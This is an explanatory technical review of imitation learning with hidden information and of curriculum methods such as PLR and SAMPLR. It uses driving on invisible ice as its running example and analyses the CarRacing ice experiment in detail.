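| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning from its own view | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

When the students had the teacher's information, the copying methods matched the teacher's performance or came close. This is good evidence that missing information caused the failures, rather than weak networks or too little training. None of these tasks involves driving, but the argument does not depend on what the hidden fact is.

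### When memory helps

If a hidden condition lasts, a student with memory may infer it. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied conditions that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as whether a day is icy. However, they found that memory can make a cloned policy worse.

The student goes wrong by treating its own past actions as evidence about the road. In the recordings, past actions were strong evidence because the expert knew whether the road was icy. Suppose the expert drives fast on 99% of sections on a dry day and on 1% on an icy day. A student trained on such recordings treats each section it has just driven fast as 99-to-1 evidence that the day is dry, even though it chose that speed itself without knowing the conditions. A wobble that is 100 times as likely on an icy day barely cancels one such section. After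 ten fast sections, the student will ignore almost any sign of ice.

Swamy and colleagues call this *latching*. They demonstrated it in a task with five levers, only one of them correct, where each pull gave noisy feedback. In some settings, the cloned policy picked a lever at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 pulls it was still right only one time in five.

The remedy is to train the student on its own behaviour. In *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, the student drives, the expert labels each moment with the action it would have taken, and the student trains on those labels. The student then learns that its own past speed gives no information about the ice. In the lever task, students trained this way matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. In two simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, adding five steps of history as input made cloned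 policies worse but caused no sharp decline in policies trained with DAgger.

Memory cannot help when ice comes in isolated patches, with each section icy independently of the others. The past then contains no information about the next section, and DAgger's labels again average 1/16. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit with simulated walking robots. When the robots moved predictably, students that copied a privileged expert through DAgger performed better and trained faster than students that used reinforcement learning. As random disturbances to the robots' movements grew, reinforcement learning overtook copying, and giving the copying students more past images did not help.

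### Limiting what the expert knows

The gap also closes if the expert stops using information the student lacks. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tried this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that reads the exact positions and speeds of all other road users, and changed its rules in two ways:

- The new expert, LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. It also keeps to the speed of nearby traffic where that is below the posted limit, since the student may not have seen the sign.
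- It drives with wider margins where the student's perception is poor. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards even when exact calculation shows no collision, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

The researchers then trained the same student on equal amounts of driving by each expert. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On 36 routes of about 2 km, switching experts raised the score from 22.5 to 34.1, averaged over three trained students. On 220 routes of about 150 m, it raised the score only from 83.6 to 84.9. The two experts drove about equally well, so the improvement came from better teaching. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes between driving well and being easy to learn from.

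Further changes to the student's network and navigation input, along with more data and sensors, raised its score on the longer routes to 62, compared with 73 for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to behaviour cloning. They also note that people who know driving had to tune their changes, and that they tested only a rule-based expert in simulation.

They did not test ice, but the rule for rain suggests that an expert for icy roads would have to ignore the friction reading and choose a speed from the temperature, the place and whatever else the student can observe. The designer must then work out how cautious to be, which is the problem copying was supposed to avoid. A careful human is a better teacher here than a program that has the friction reading, because the human cannot see clear ice either and slows down on any cold morning. The student can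 copy this if it has a thermometer, but a human who slowed down because of a radio forecast again has information that the student lacks.

RAIL, the method of Mammadov and colleagues, automatically limits the teacher to what the student can also observe. It records what each observes at the same moment and trains two networks to turn both observations into the same short code. The teacher must act on this code alone. In the Corners task, guesses of the goal based on the teacher's code were right 25.4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The teacher had learned to search the corners, and the student could do the same. The method requires matched observations from both sides, and it has not been proven to remove all the information that only the teacher has.

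Song and colleagues had some success with a cruder approach. They trained experts under stronger random disturbances than the student would face, and some of these experts were better teachers than one trained for the actual conditions. An expert trained under stronger disturbances depends less on knowing its exact state.

### Skids that good drivers never have

A careful driver slows down in time and so rarely has to recover from a skid. A student that copies this driver would learn little about skids, even if it had all the driver's information. Behaviour cloning teaches the student what to do only in situations the driver encountered. A small error can put the student in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make another error.

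These errors add up quickly. If a student has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers, it spends on average about 5 steps of a 100-step drive off course, and about 19 of a 200-step drive. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* describes a method called DART, which deliberately disturbs the expert's driving so that the recordings include recoveries. Recording recoveries from skids on ice should also be done in a simulator or on a closed track.

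DAgger can supply recoveries too, if the expert can recover. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, trained a privileged teacher by reinforcement learning in a simple simulator without images. Collisions and leaving the road carried penalties but did not end the drive, so the teacher learned to recover from them. It then labelled the drives of two camera-based students in a simulator built from real recordings. The students' scores, out of 100, rose from 26.5 to 41.8 and from 3.9 to 37.1. Cloning human drivers on the same training scenes gave 12.8 and 25.2.

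The teacher scored 64.8. Da Col and colleagues say possible reasons for the gap include the difference between the teacher's inputs and the students' camera images, mismatched output formats, and short training. A teacher that handles skids would also need a simulator that models tyre slip realistically.

### Learning from rewards where copying fails

Reinforcement learning avoids the imitation gap because the student learns from the results of its own actions. On the road with one icy section in sixteen, driving fast loses about 62 units per section on average, while slowing down loses nothing, so the student has a reason to slow down even though no expert demonstrated it.

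The drawback of reinforcement learning is that it needs far more practice than copying. When Da Col and colleagues gave teacher and student the same information, the student needed 6,800 practice drives to reach 95% of the teacher's score by copying, and 6.2 million by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also never find a good policy if random attempts are unlikely to reach it. In the door puzzle it scored 0, because random attempts did not produce the code.

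Weihs and colleagues therefore combined imitation with reinforcement learning in a method called ADVISOR. It trains a second policy purely by imitation and measures the distance d between that policy's action and the teacher's at each moment. The student gives imitation a weight of e^(−αd), where α is a setting, and gives the remaining weight to reinforcement learning. ADVISOR scored 1 in the door puzzle, the best possible score without knowing which door is good. When navigating to a given point in realistic buildings, it succeeded 88% of the time, against 79% for reinforcement learning alone and 77% for imitation alone. On the harder task of finding a named object, reinforcement learning alone did slightly better, at 32% against ADVISOR's 30%.

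Rare ice is difficult for this method. With α = 1, imitation would get a weight of 15/16 on dry sections and 1/16 on icy ones, so the student would keep copying the expert's fast driving on most of the road and learn from rewards mainly on the ice. Weihs and colleagues mention a variant that uses the largest distance among all states that look alike. This would reduce the weight of imitation to 1/16 on every section, so the student would learn almost entirely from rewards.

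Those rewards depend on how often the training road is icy. A student that meets ice on half of its practice sections will learn a speed suited to that much ice, even if the road it later drives on is almost always dry.

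## Why can extra practice on ice teach the wrong lesson, and how can this be corrected?

An agent that trains with ice at its true rate gets little practice on it. If one day in a hundred is icy, only about 100 of 10,000 training drives will be icy. Extra icy drives would give the agent more chances to learn to recover from a slide, but would also make it too cautious on dry roads. Jiang and colleagues built their study of icy roads around this dilemma.

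Extra practice on ice teaches a driving agent how to steer and use the pedals when the car slides, which is as useful on a real road as in training. It also teaches the agent how likely ice is in training before there is any sign of it, and that likelihood is different on a real road.

A *curriculum* chooses which environments the agent trains in, and how often. Statisticians use the term *covariate shift* when inputs occur with different frequencies in training and in use. Jiang and colleagues call the mismatch that a curriculum creates *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) adds that this shift comes on top of another, because an agent's training data already change whenever its behaviour does.

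### When the training rate matters

The shift is often harmless, and Bayes' rule shows when. Write θ for the hidden conditions of a drive and τ for everything the agent has observed and done so far. On the real road, the probability of θ given that history is

P_true(θ | τ) ∝ P_true(θ) × P(τ | θ).

The second factor is the chance of this history under conditions θ. It depends on physics and on the agent's own actions, so it is the same in training and in use. A curriculum changes only the first factor, replacing P_true(θ) with its own rate. The return the agent can expect from continuing with policy π is

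V_true(π | τ) = Σ_θ P_true(θ | τ) × V(π | τ, θ).

If the history fits only one θ, that θ has a probability of 1 whatever the rates were. The sum then has a single term, and the training rate has no effect on the best action. If several values of θ still fit, the training rate affects their weights, so the best policy in training may differ from the best policy on the road. The curriculum must also include, at least occasionally, every condition that occurs in reality.

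In the earlier speed-choice example, one day in a hundred is icy, and the agent should speed up after four ice-free sections. An agent trained with ice on half of its days would wait for 24 ice-free sections. Over a route of 100 sections, it would save about 75 units per drive instead of 91. After a slip, both agents would drive the same way, because the slip shows that the day is icy. A reliable morning report would also remove the difference, so a designer whose agent receives one can safely train it on as many icy days as needed. The training would still need the right chance of ice on each section of an icy day, because the report does not show where the patches are.

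### A choice between two fruits

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small dungeon game. The agent has to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way. In the last room it eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the game shows which. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct 70% of the time.

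Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. If q is the share of games in which the apple is correct, the two choices earn the same on average when 3q = 10(1 − q), which gives q = 10/13.

| How often the apple is correct | Average from always eating the apple | Average from always eating the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (true rate) | 2.10 | 3.00 |
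| 77% (10/13) | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.50 |

An agent that trains with the apple correct 85% of the time will learn to eat apples. In the real game, eating apples earns it 2.1 instead of 3.0, no matter how good it has become at kicking down doors. More training at 85% would only strengthen its preference for the wrong fruit.

### How a curriculum picks its levels

The simplest way to vary training is *domain randomisation*, which draws each training environment, or *level*, at random from a fixed distribution. If that distribution matches reality, the agent learns the right rates, but it may learn little else because the levels it could learn from can be very rare. Jiang (2023) points out in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that this problem gets worse as more things can vary. In the fruit game, domain randomisation used the correct 70%, but its agents averaged only about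 1.0 after 200 million steps. They had trouble getting through the rooms and never learned to choose the banana consistently.

*Prioritized Level Replay*, or PLR, looks for levels on which the agent still has something to gain. It ranks them by regret, which measures how much worse the agent does on a level than the best possible policy for that level:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

Here U is the expected return and π*_θ is the best policy for level θ. A level the agent has mastered has no regret, and neither does one that nobody could solve, such as a track so icy that no car could stay on it. The version of PLR that Jiang and colleagues used works as follows:

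1. With a set probability, it draws a new random level and lets the agent play it without learning from it. It then estimates the regret and stores the level if the estimate is high enough.
2. Otherwise, it replays a stored level, trains the agent on it and updates the estimate.

PLR replays a level with probability (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C. P_S is larger for levels with higher scores, and P_C is larger for levels with older scores, since a score becomes outdated as the agent improves. For example, if one level has a score of 3 and last came up 10 episodes ago, and another has a score of 1 and last came up 30 episodes ago, then PLR has a 60% chance of replaying the first and a 40% chance of replaying the second. This assumes that ρ is 0.3, P_S is proportional to the score, and P_C is proportional to the number of episodes since the level last came up.

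Computing exact regret requires the best policy for each level, which nobody has, so PLR estimates it from the agent's surprise. While learning, the agent also keeps a prediction V of the return still to come. At each step the surprise is

δ_t = r_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t),

the reward just received plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The usual score, the *positive value loss*, adds up the surprises that follow each moment, giving later ones less weight. It sets negative sums to zero and averages the results over the episode.

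Replaying high-regret levels in the fruit game distorts the share of apple levels. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on every apple level and none on banana levels, so PLR replays apple levels. Once their share passes 10/13, the agent does better by eating apples. Banana levels then have a regret of 10, so PLR replays those instead. In the experiment, the share of apple levels swung widely during training, and PLR's agents did worse than those trained with domain randomisation.

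Even without the swings, the result would be slightly wrong. In theory, the process settles when the agent eats the apple 3/13 of the time, which gives a regret of 2.31 on both kinds of level. This is the *minimax regret* policy, which makes the largest regret on any level as small as possible. At the true rate it earns 2.79, less than the 3.0 from always eating the banana, because minimax regret does not depend on how often each level occurs.

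### Keeping the true rate

The most direct correction is to stop the curriculum from controlling the hidden parameter. PLR still chooses the number and layout of the rooms, but the designer redraws the correct fruit at the true rate for every game. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. In the fruit game, agents got through more rooms with it than with the other two methods, and whenever they reached the end, they learned to eat the banana.

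Naive grounding does no harm here because the correct fruit affects only the final reward, so apple levels teach no skill that banana levels don't. Ice is different because it changes how the car moves throughout the drive. With naive grounding, PLR can select difficult bends for practice but not difficult ice.

Another possibility is to train on plenty of ice and weight each drive to reflect how often its conditions really occur. If there is ice on half of the training days but only one real day in a hundred, each icy drive gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each dry drive gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. This restores the true average, but the agent then learns only a fiftieth as much from each slide, which undoes much of the benefit of the extra practice.

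### SAMPLR: extra ice, true odds

Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), uses PLR to select the situations in which the agent practises, but evaluates the agent's actions in them using the true probabilities of what happens next.

In their driving task, every tile of a track has the same chance q of being icy. Each track has its own q, which comes from a distribution called Beta(1, 15). Its average is 1/16, and high values are rare. After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, Bayes' rule gives the next tile a probability of ice of

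(1 + N₊) / (16 + N₊ + N₋).

One training step of SAMPLR then goes like this:

1. PLR picks a track to replay, for example one with ice on half of its tiles, where the agent's estimated regret is high.
2. The agent drives along it while the program counts the icy and dry tiles it has passed.
3. A second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car. It keeps the ice on tiles the car has already reached and redraws the ice on all the others, using the probabilities that the counts imply.
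4. The agent chooses an action, and the second simulator works out the reward and the next state. Jiang and colleagues call this a *fictitious transition*, because it need not match what happens on the replayed track.
5. The learning algorithm computes the surprise δ from the fictitious reward and states, and uses it to update the policy. PLR also uses it to update the track's score.

Before each step, the second simulator copies the car's state from the replayed track, so the agent keeps getting into the trouble that this track causes. Although half of the track's tiles are icy, the second simulator initially gives the next tile only a 1/16 probability of ice. This probability rises to 31% after 20 tiles, ten of them icy, and to 44% after 100 tiles, 50 of them icy. The agent therefore gets practice at sliding and learns to be careful after several slides, but it does not learn to creep into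 the first bend of every drive.

SAMPLR adapts this idea from Off-Belief Learning, a method for training agents that cooperate. In Off-Belief Learning, an agent interprets its partner's past moves as if the partner had been following a fixed, known policy, which stops the agent from reading hidden messages into those moves. SAMPLR treats the curriculum as the partner and trains the agent as if ice had been appearing at its true rate.

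As a formula, SAMPLR maximises

U_D(π) = E_{τ∼D}[U_true(π | τ)],

where D is the distribution of histories that arise in training, and U_true(π | τ) is the expected return after history τ if hidden conditions occur at their true rates. The curriculum may change D, but it has no influence on U_true. With naive grounding, D also follows the true rates, and the formula becomes the ordinary average return.

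### What the theorem guarantees

Training at the true rates can at best guarantee that a policy is close to optimal on average, and such a policy can still do badly on rare kinds of track. If one track in a thousand is of a certain kind, a policy that loses 500 points on every such track loses only half a point on average.

Jiang and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee, *robust Bayes-optimality*, for SAMPLR. If training succeeds to within a margin ε, the policy is within ε of the best on every level that can occur, including the rarest. The proof relies on the curriculum having found the levels where the policy falls furthest short, so if the shortfall is at most ε there, it is at most ε on every other level.

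"The best" here means the best an agent could do knowing only the true odds and its own history. An agent may take the first icy bend of a winter too fast and leave the road without violating the theorem, because ice was unlikely and there had been no sign of it. But the theorem implies that the agent will respond well to slides it has already had, even on tracks far icier than almost any real road.

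The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **The simulator can start from any chosen state.** Most simulators can do this, or engineers can modify them to do it. A real car cannot. Training with the second simulator took 42 hours in the driving experiment, compared with 24 for the other methods.
- **The designer knows the true rates.** Sample drives can supply an estimate, but Jiang and colleagues warn that any bias in the estimate will carry over to the policy.
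- **The policy can use the whole history.** It can then choose the best action for each history separately, and it does not matter how often each one comes up in training.
- **Training finds the worst levels and a nearly optimal response to them.** In practice, PLR has only rough estimates of regret to search with.

The driving experiment did not fully meet the third condition. The network that Jiang and colleagues describe processes the current image and has no memory, so if the images match, it must respond the same way after 50 dry tiles as after ten slides. The best compromise depends on how often each history comes up in training. The curriculum controls that frequency, so some of the bias can return. At the true ice rate, SAMPLR's agents still drove about as well as those trained with naive grounding, and they drove better on icier tracks.

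### Can a curriculum get stuck on hidden ice?

Later experiments support the premise that regret can be used to find rare situations and make them common in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With domain randomisation, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese rather than the corner. With regret-based curricula, 1% was enough. However, the mouse could see the whole maze, so the extra practice could not give it a false idea of something hidden.

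When conditions are hidden, training an agent where its regret is highest can backfire. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, mixed ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones where the goal was in one of two identical-looking arms. The agent could only guess which arm, so its average regret on the T-mazes never fell below 1, while its regret on ordinary mazes never exceeded 0.9. PLR, using exact regret, therefore trained the agent almost entirely on T-mazes, where it had nothing more to learn, and the agent did badly on ordinary ones.

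A bend that may have clear ice on it is like a T-maze. An agent has high regret if it takes the bend fast when there is ice, and some regret if it takes it slowly when the road is dry. More practice cannot remove both. A curriculum that keeps returning to such bends could neglect others where the agent would improve. Beukman and colleagues also point out that the curriculum may stop including some conditions altogether, which would violate SAMPLR's assumption that training covers everything that can happen.

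The proposed remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret levels first. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in the situations those levels produce and moves on to levels that the agent can tell apart from them. This solves the problem of neglected levels but does not restore the true odds. In the fruit game, the agent would keep the minimax regret policy and still eat the apple 3/13 of the time.

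It is unclear how serious the problem would be for SAMPLR, which Beukman and colleagues did not test. They designed their experiments to expose the problem, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major one in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that practical estimates of regret are too inaccurate for a curriculum to consistently select the levels that cause it.

### Do the scores measure regret?

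In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked those estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. They tested positive value loss, which SAMPLR uses, and MaxMC, which compares the highest return so far on a level with the agent's predictions. MaxMC scores rose slightly with the success rate and were unrelated to how much the agent could still learn. Positive value loss was a little better, but it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had already mastered.

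The theory held up better than the regret estimates. When Rutherford and colleagues used a close approximation of true regret and only solvable levels, the curriculum did very well. Accurate estimates matter for SAMPLR because its theorem assumes that the curriculum finds the levels with the highest regret. If the scores favor other levels, the fictitious transitions still correct the odds, but the guarantee for rare levels no longer holds.

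It is also unclear which estimate is better. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), MaxMC gave significantly better results than positive value loss, though the latter may have needed more tuning. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that both tend to miss hard levels. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it expected, but on a hard level it usually does worse. MaxMC needs at least one very good attempt, which is unlikely on a hard level.

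Two proposed replacements work better in their own tests, but hidden ice would cause difficulties for both:

- *Learnability* is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is highest for levels the agent solves half of the time. A curriculum based on it beat PLR and domain randomisation in all four of Rutherford and colleagues' test domains, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted it. Rutherford and colleagues limit it to tasks with a simple pass or fail and no element of chance. If the ice changes each time a track comes up, an agent that already drives as well as possible may still fail half of the time, and the track keeps the highest possible score.
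- Mead and colleagues measure how far the outcome fell short of the best prospects the agent had along the way. This finds hard levels more reliably than the older scores. But a car that is doing well until it slides on invisible ice also falls far short of its prospects, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

### Unknown rates and simpler curricula

SAMPLR needs the true rates, but a designer may have only a collection of examples. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) trained a generative network on 512 example levels and used it to generate similar ones. In the task, the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, but patches of moss tended to lie near the goal and lava far from it. Existing curriculum methods drifted away from this pattern, and their agents did poorly on new levels that followed it. DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method, which is independent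 evidence that the shift does harm. For driving, records of where and when roads freeze could serve as the example levels. However, DRED still chooses which levels to replay by score and, unlike SAMPLR, does not correct the odds afterwards.

A regret-based curriculum may also be more complex than the task requires. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots that could not see the terrain. The table shows how often three of the robots crossed random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty without falling.

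| Training method | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation at full difficulty | 35% | 20% | 21% |
| PLR | 46% | 24% | 34% |
| Easy terrain only | 62% | 33% | 60% |
| Terrain that gets harder as the robot succeeds | 62% | 34% | 60% |

PLR outperformed plain domain randomisation, but training only on easy terrain did better than either. On stairs, trenches and other structured terrain that none of the methods had used in training, easy-terrain training no longer outperformed PLR. Training on gradually harder terrain still outperformed both on these three robots.

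A driving agent could train in the same way, starting on dry tracks and meeting more ice as it improves. This would probably make the skill easier to learn, and it doesn't require estimating regret. But by the end of training the agent would be driving on far more ice than any real road has, so the designer would still have to correct for the extra ice.

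## What happened when agents were trained on tracks with invisible ice?

Jiang and colleagues tested a training method called SAMPLR in a racing game with ice that the agent cannot see. SAMPLR replays difficult icy tracks but evaluates each action as if the ice ahead occurred at its true rate. When 40% of a track was icy, agents trained with SAMPLR scored about twice as many points as those trained with the next best method. On tracks with a normal amount of ice, they did as well as any others.

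### The game

The game is a version of CarRacing, a standard test in which an agent drives a small car around a closed track, viewed from above. At each step the agent receives a colour image of 96 × 96 pixels. The top 84 rows show the car and the track, and the bottom 12 show a dashboard. The agent sets the steering, throttle and brakes, and the program keeps those settings for eight frames. Tang's *car racing*, a modified copy of the standard game's code, runs at 50 frames a second. At that rate, the agent makes one decision every 0.16 seconds.

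A track consists of L tiles. The agent earns 1000/L points for each tile it reaches for the first time and loses 0.1 points per step. A car that completes the lap in 2,000 steps therefore scores 800, the same as a car that covers 85% of the lap in 500 steps and then slides off for good. There is no separate penalty for leaving the track, but the program ends the drive if the car strays too far.

Icy tiles look like the others but have a friction coefficient of zero, so a car on them cannot speed up, brake or turn. Real ice is less slippery, with a coefficient of about 0.1.

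Jiang and colleagues wanted most tracks to have little or no ice, as real roads do on most days. They drew each track's ice rate, the chance that any one tile is icy, from the Beta(1, 15) distribution, so the share of tracks with a rate above x is (1 − x)¹⁵. The average rate is 6.25%, but half of the tracks have a rate below 4.5%, and only about 1 in 2,100 has a rate above 40%.

SAMPLR updates this distribution by adding the number of icy tiles so far to the first number and the number of clear tiles to the second. If 12 of the first 40 tiles were icy, the distribution would be Beta(13, 43), and the expected ice rate would be 13/(13 + 43), or 23%. If all 40 were clear, the rate would be 1/56, or 1.8%. The starting distribution carries as much weight as 16 tiles, one of them icy, so a single icy tile at the start raises the expected rate only from 6.25% to 2/17, about 12%. In the earlier speed-choice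 example, by contrast, one slip proved that the day was icy.

Each training run lasted 5 million steps, or 40 million frames, which is about nine days of driving at 50 frames a second. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four methods and tested them on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. According to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), which introduced these test tracks, the training-track generator cannot produce them because it builds each track from only 12 control points.

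### The scores

The table gives average scores and standard errors over the ten runs. "Ungrounded PLR" lets the curriculum set the ice along with everything else. Naive grounding lets the curriculum set the shape of the track but samples the ice at the true rate.

| Ice on the test tracks | Training tracks with more ice | Domain randomisation | Ungrounded PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
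| True distribution, 6.25% on average | – | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 1 in 28 | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 1 in 2,100 | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | 1 in 930,000 | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | 1 in 30 billion | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

Naive grounding and SAMPLR did equally well at the true ice rate, so training on extra ice did not make SAMPLR's agents too cautious for normal conditions. At 40% ice, naive grounding did no better than domain randomisation, so choosing harder track shapes did not prepare agents for very icy tracks. SAMPLR's lead there probably came from the extra ice in training.

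SAMPLR's results at 40% ice also varied less. Judging by the standard errors, its ten agents differed from one another by about 35 points, compared with 120 to 130 points for the other methods. This matters to a designer who can train only one agent.

Jiang and colleagues report that SAMPLR's lead is statistically significant at p < 0.001 for 40% and 60% ice and at p < 0.05 for 80%, but the standard errors in the table suggest weaker evidence. At 40% ice, SAMPLR leads domain randomisation by 100 points with a standard error of about 42. If each of the ten runs counts as one observation, the p-value is roughly 0.04, and the other comparisons with domain randomisation and naive grounding at 40% and 60% ice give about 0.01 to 0.02. The published p-values may come from counting each drive as an observation, which would overstate the evidence because drives by the same agent are not independent.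 The lead at 40% and 60% ice is still probably real, but at 80% the difference from domain randomisation is only 1.5 standard errors.

The highest ice rates were far outside what any of the agents had practised. Training was split into 40,000 stretches of 125 steps each. Even if each stretch had used a new track, only about 19 tracks would have had more than 40% ice, and most likely none would have had more than 60%. SAMPLR draws its new tracks from the same distribution, so it could return to the few very icy tracks it found but could not create icier ones.

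### Why ungrounded PLR avoided ice

Agents trained with ungrounded PLR met less ice than those trained with domain randomisation, even though PLR looks for difficult tracks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the low scores available on icy tracks, since regret can be large only where high scores are possible. If the best policy scores 900 on a dry track and 100 on a very icy one, an agent that reaches two-thirds of the best score on each has a regret of 300 on the dry track and only 33 on the icy one.

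PLR's estimate of regret probably added to this. It counts only outcomes that are better than the agent expected, and an unexpected slide almost always makes the outcome worse, so slides add little to a track's score.

SAMPLR exposed its agents to more ice per tile than the other methods did, possibly because it redraws the tiles ahead using the true odds of ice. After a slide on a very icy track, the car is in an awkward position but the road ahead is mostly clear, so it can still gain many points by recovering well.

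Ungrounded PLR trained on too little ice, so its poor result at the true ice rate is not an example of an agent driving too cautiously on dry roads after training on too much. The experiment also has no direct test for excessive caution, because none of the four methods trained on extra ice without correcting the odds. Domain randomisation with 30% ice, for example, might have matched SAMPLR on the iciest tracks. In theory, it would have done worse at the true rate, but the experiment does not show by how much.

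### What an agent can do about frictionless ice

A car with all four wheels on frictionless ice moves in a straight line at constant speed. If it was rotating when it arrived, it keeps rotating at the same rate. The steering, throttle and brakes have no effect until a wheel reaches a surface with some grip.

Suppose such a patch covers 10 m of the 50 m radius bend from the earlier examples. At any speed, the car drifts 10²/(2 × 50) = 1 m outwards while crossing the ice, because the road curves away, and it leaves the ice travelling about 11° away from the direction of the road. How far it drifts after that depends on its speed. On dry asphalt with μ = 0.8, a car at 15 m/s drifts another 1.3 m before its tyres bring it back parallel to the lane, while a car at 7 m/s drifts only another 0.14 m.

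A skilled agent therefore reaches the ice at a suitable speed and heading, and responds well afterwards. On a straight stretch, a car that isn't rotating when it reaches the ice glides across. In a bend, a slower car has more grip left to recover.

Most icy patches in the game are short enough to leave the agent some control. A standard tile in Tang's code is 3.5 units long, and Tang's physics code, *car dynamics*, places the axles 3.24 units apart. On a single icy tile, the front and rear wheels therefore lose their grip one after the other. The agent can still steer or brake with the axle that has grip, but a car that loses only its rear grip in a bend may start to spin, which can be worse than losing all grip at once. At the average ice rate, only one icy tile in 16 has another directly after it. At 80% ice, the average patch is five tiles long.

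The negative scores at 80% ice also reflect cars that barely moved. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so an average of −111 means a typical drive lasted well over 1,000 steps with little progress. On some drives, the car may have been stuck from the start, because it has rear-wheel drive and cannot pull away from rest with both rear wheels on ice. Unless the program keeps ice off the starting area, this could happen on about four drives in five, which would leave little room for any training method to help.

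### What the dashboard reveals

The agent cannot see ice, but a single image, which includes a dashboard, may show that the car is already sliding. Jiang and colleagues say the dashboard displays the agent's latest action and its return. Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the official documentation of the standard game, lists the car's true speed, four wheel sensors, the steering wheel's position and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is rotating.

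If the icy version kept these indicators, the agent had much of what it needed to recognise a slide. In Tang's code, the bars for the car's speed and each wheel's speed are almost equally high when the wheels roll freely. If the agent brakes on ice, the wheel bars shrink while the speed bar stays the same. If it accelerates, the bars for the rear wheels grow. The view of the track also turns to follow the car's direction of travel, so a car moving partly sideways appears rotated in the image.

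These signals are coarse, because even at 50 units (about 14 standard tiles) per second, the speed bar is only a little over two pixels high. Even so, *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* found that agents on ice-free tracks did better with the dashboard than without it. At 50 units per second, the car also travels 8 units between decisions, so it can cross a single icy tile between one image and the next.

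An agent can also learn about grip from the view of the road alone. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) describes an agent that learned to brake at the limit of grip without locking its wheels, although it had no wheel-speed signals. It needed about 10 million steps to learn to get around the track and about 1 billion to reach the level of a professional human driver. The simulators differ, but this suggests that the agents in the ice experiment, which trained for 5 million steps, may have been well short of what a good driver could do.

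### An agent that cannot remember ice

Even a perfect dashboard would show only the current slide, and the network has no memory, so it cannot count earlier ones. The displayed score may give a little information about earlier trouble, but a low score can also mean that the drive has just begun.

SAMPLR's agents could not have worked out that a track was unusually icy and slowed down for the rest of it, so their improvement must have come either from driving more carefully everywhere or from handling slides and awkward positions better when the image showed them. Greater care everywhere would probably have lowered scores at the true ice rate, but SAMPLR scored no lower than naive grounding there, so better recovery is the more likely explanation. The scores alone cannot confirm this because they combine speed and distance in one number.

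On a typical track, adding memory might make little difference. Forty clear tiles lower the expected ice rate from about 6% to 2%, which gives little reason to change speed. On a track with 40% ice, the first 100 tiles would raise the expected rate to about 35%, so an agent with memory could slow down and might well score more than 195. Jiang and colleagues used a network with memory in their fruit game, so repeating the driving experiment with one would be a natural next step.

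### Limits of the experiment

SAMPLR had a perfect model of the car and the ice, and it even counted icy tiles that the agent had crossed without noticing anything. Jiang and colleagues chose this setup to separate the effect of correcting the odds from errors in a learned model. The experiment therefore does not show how well SAMPLR would work with an approximate model or the wrong ice rate.

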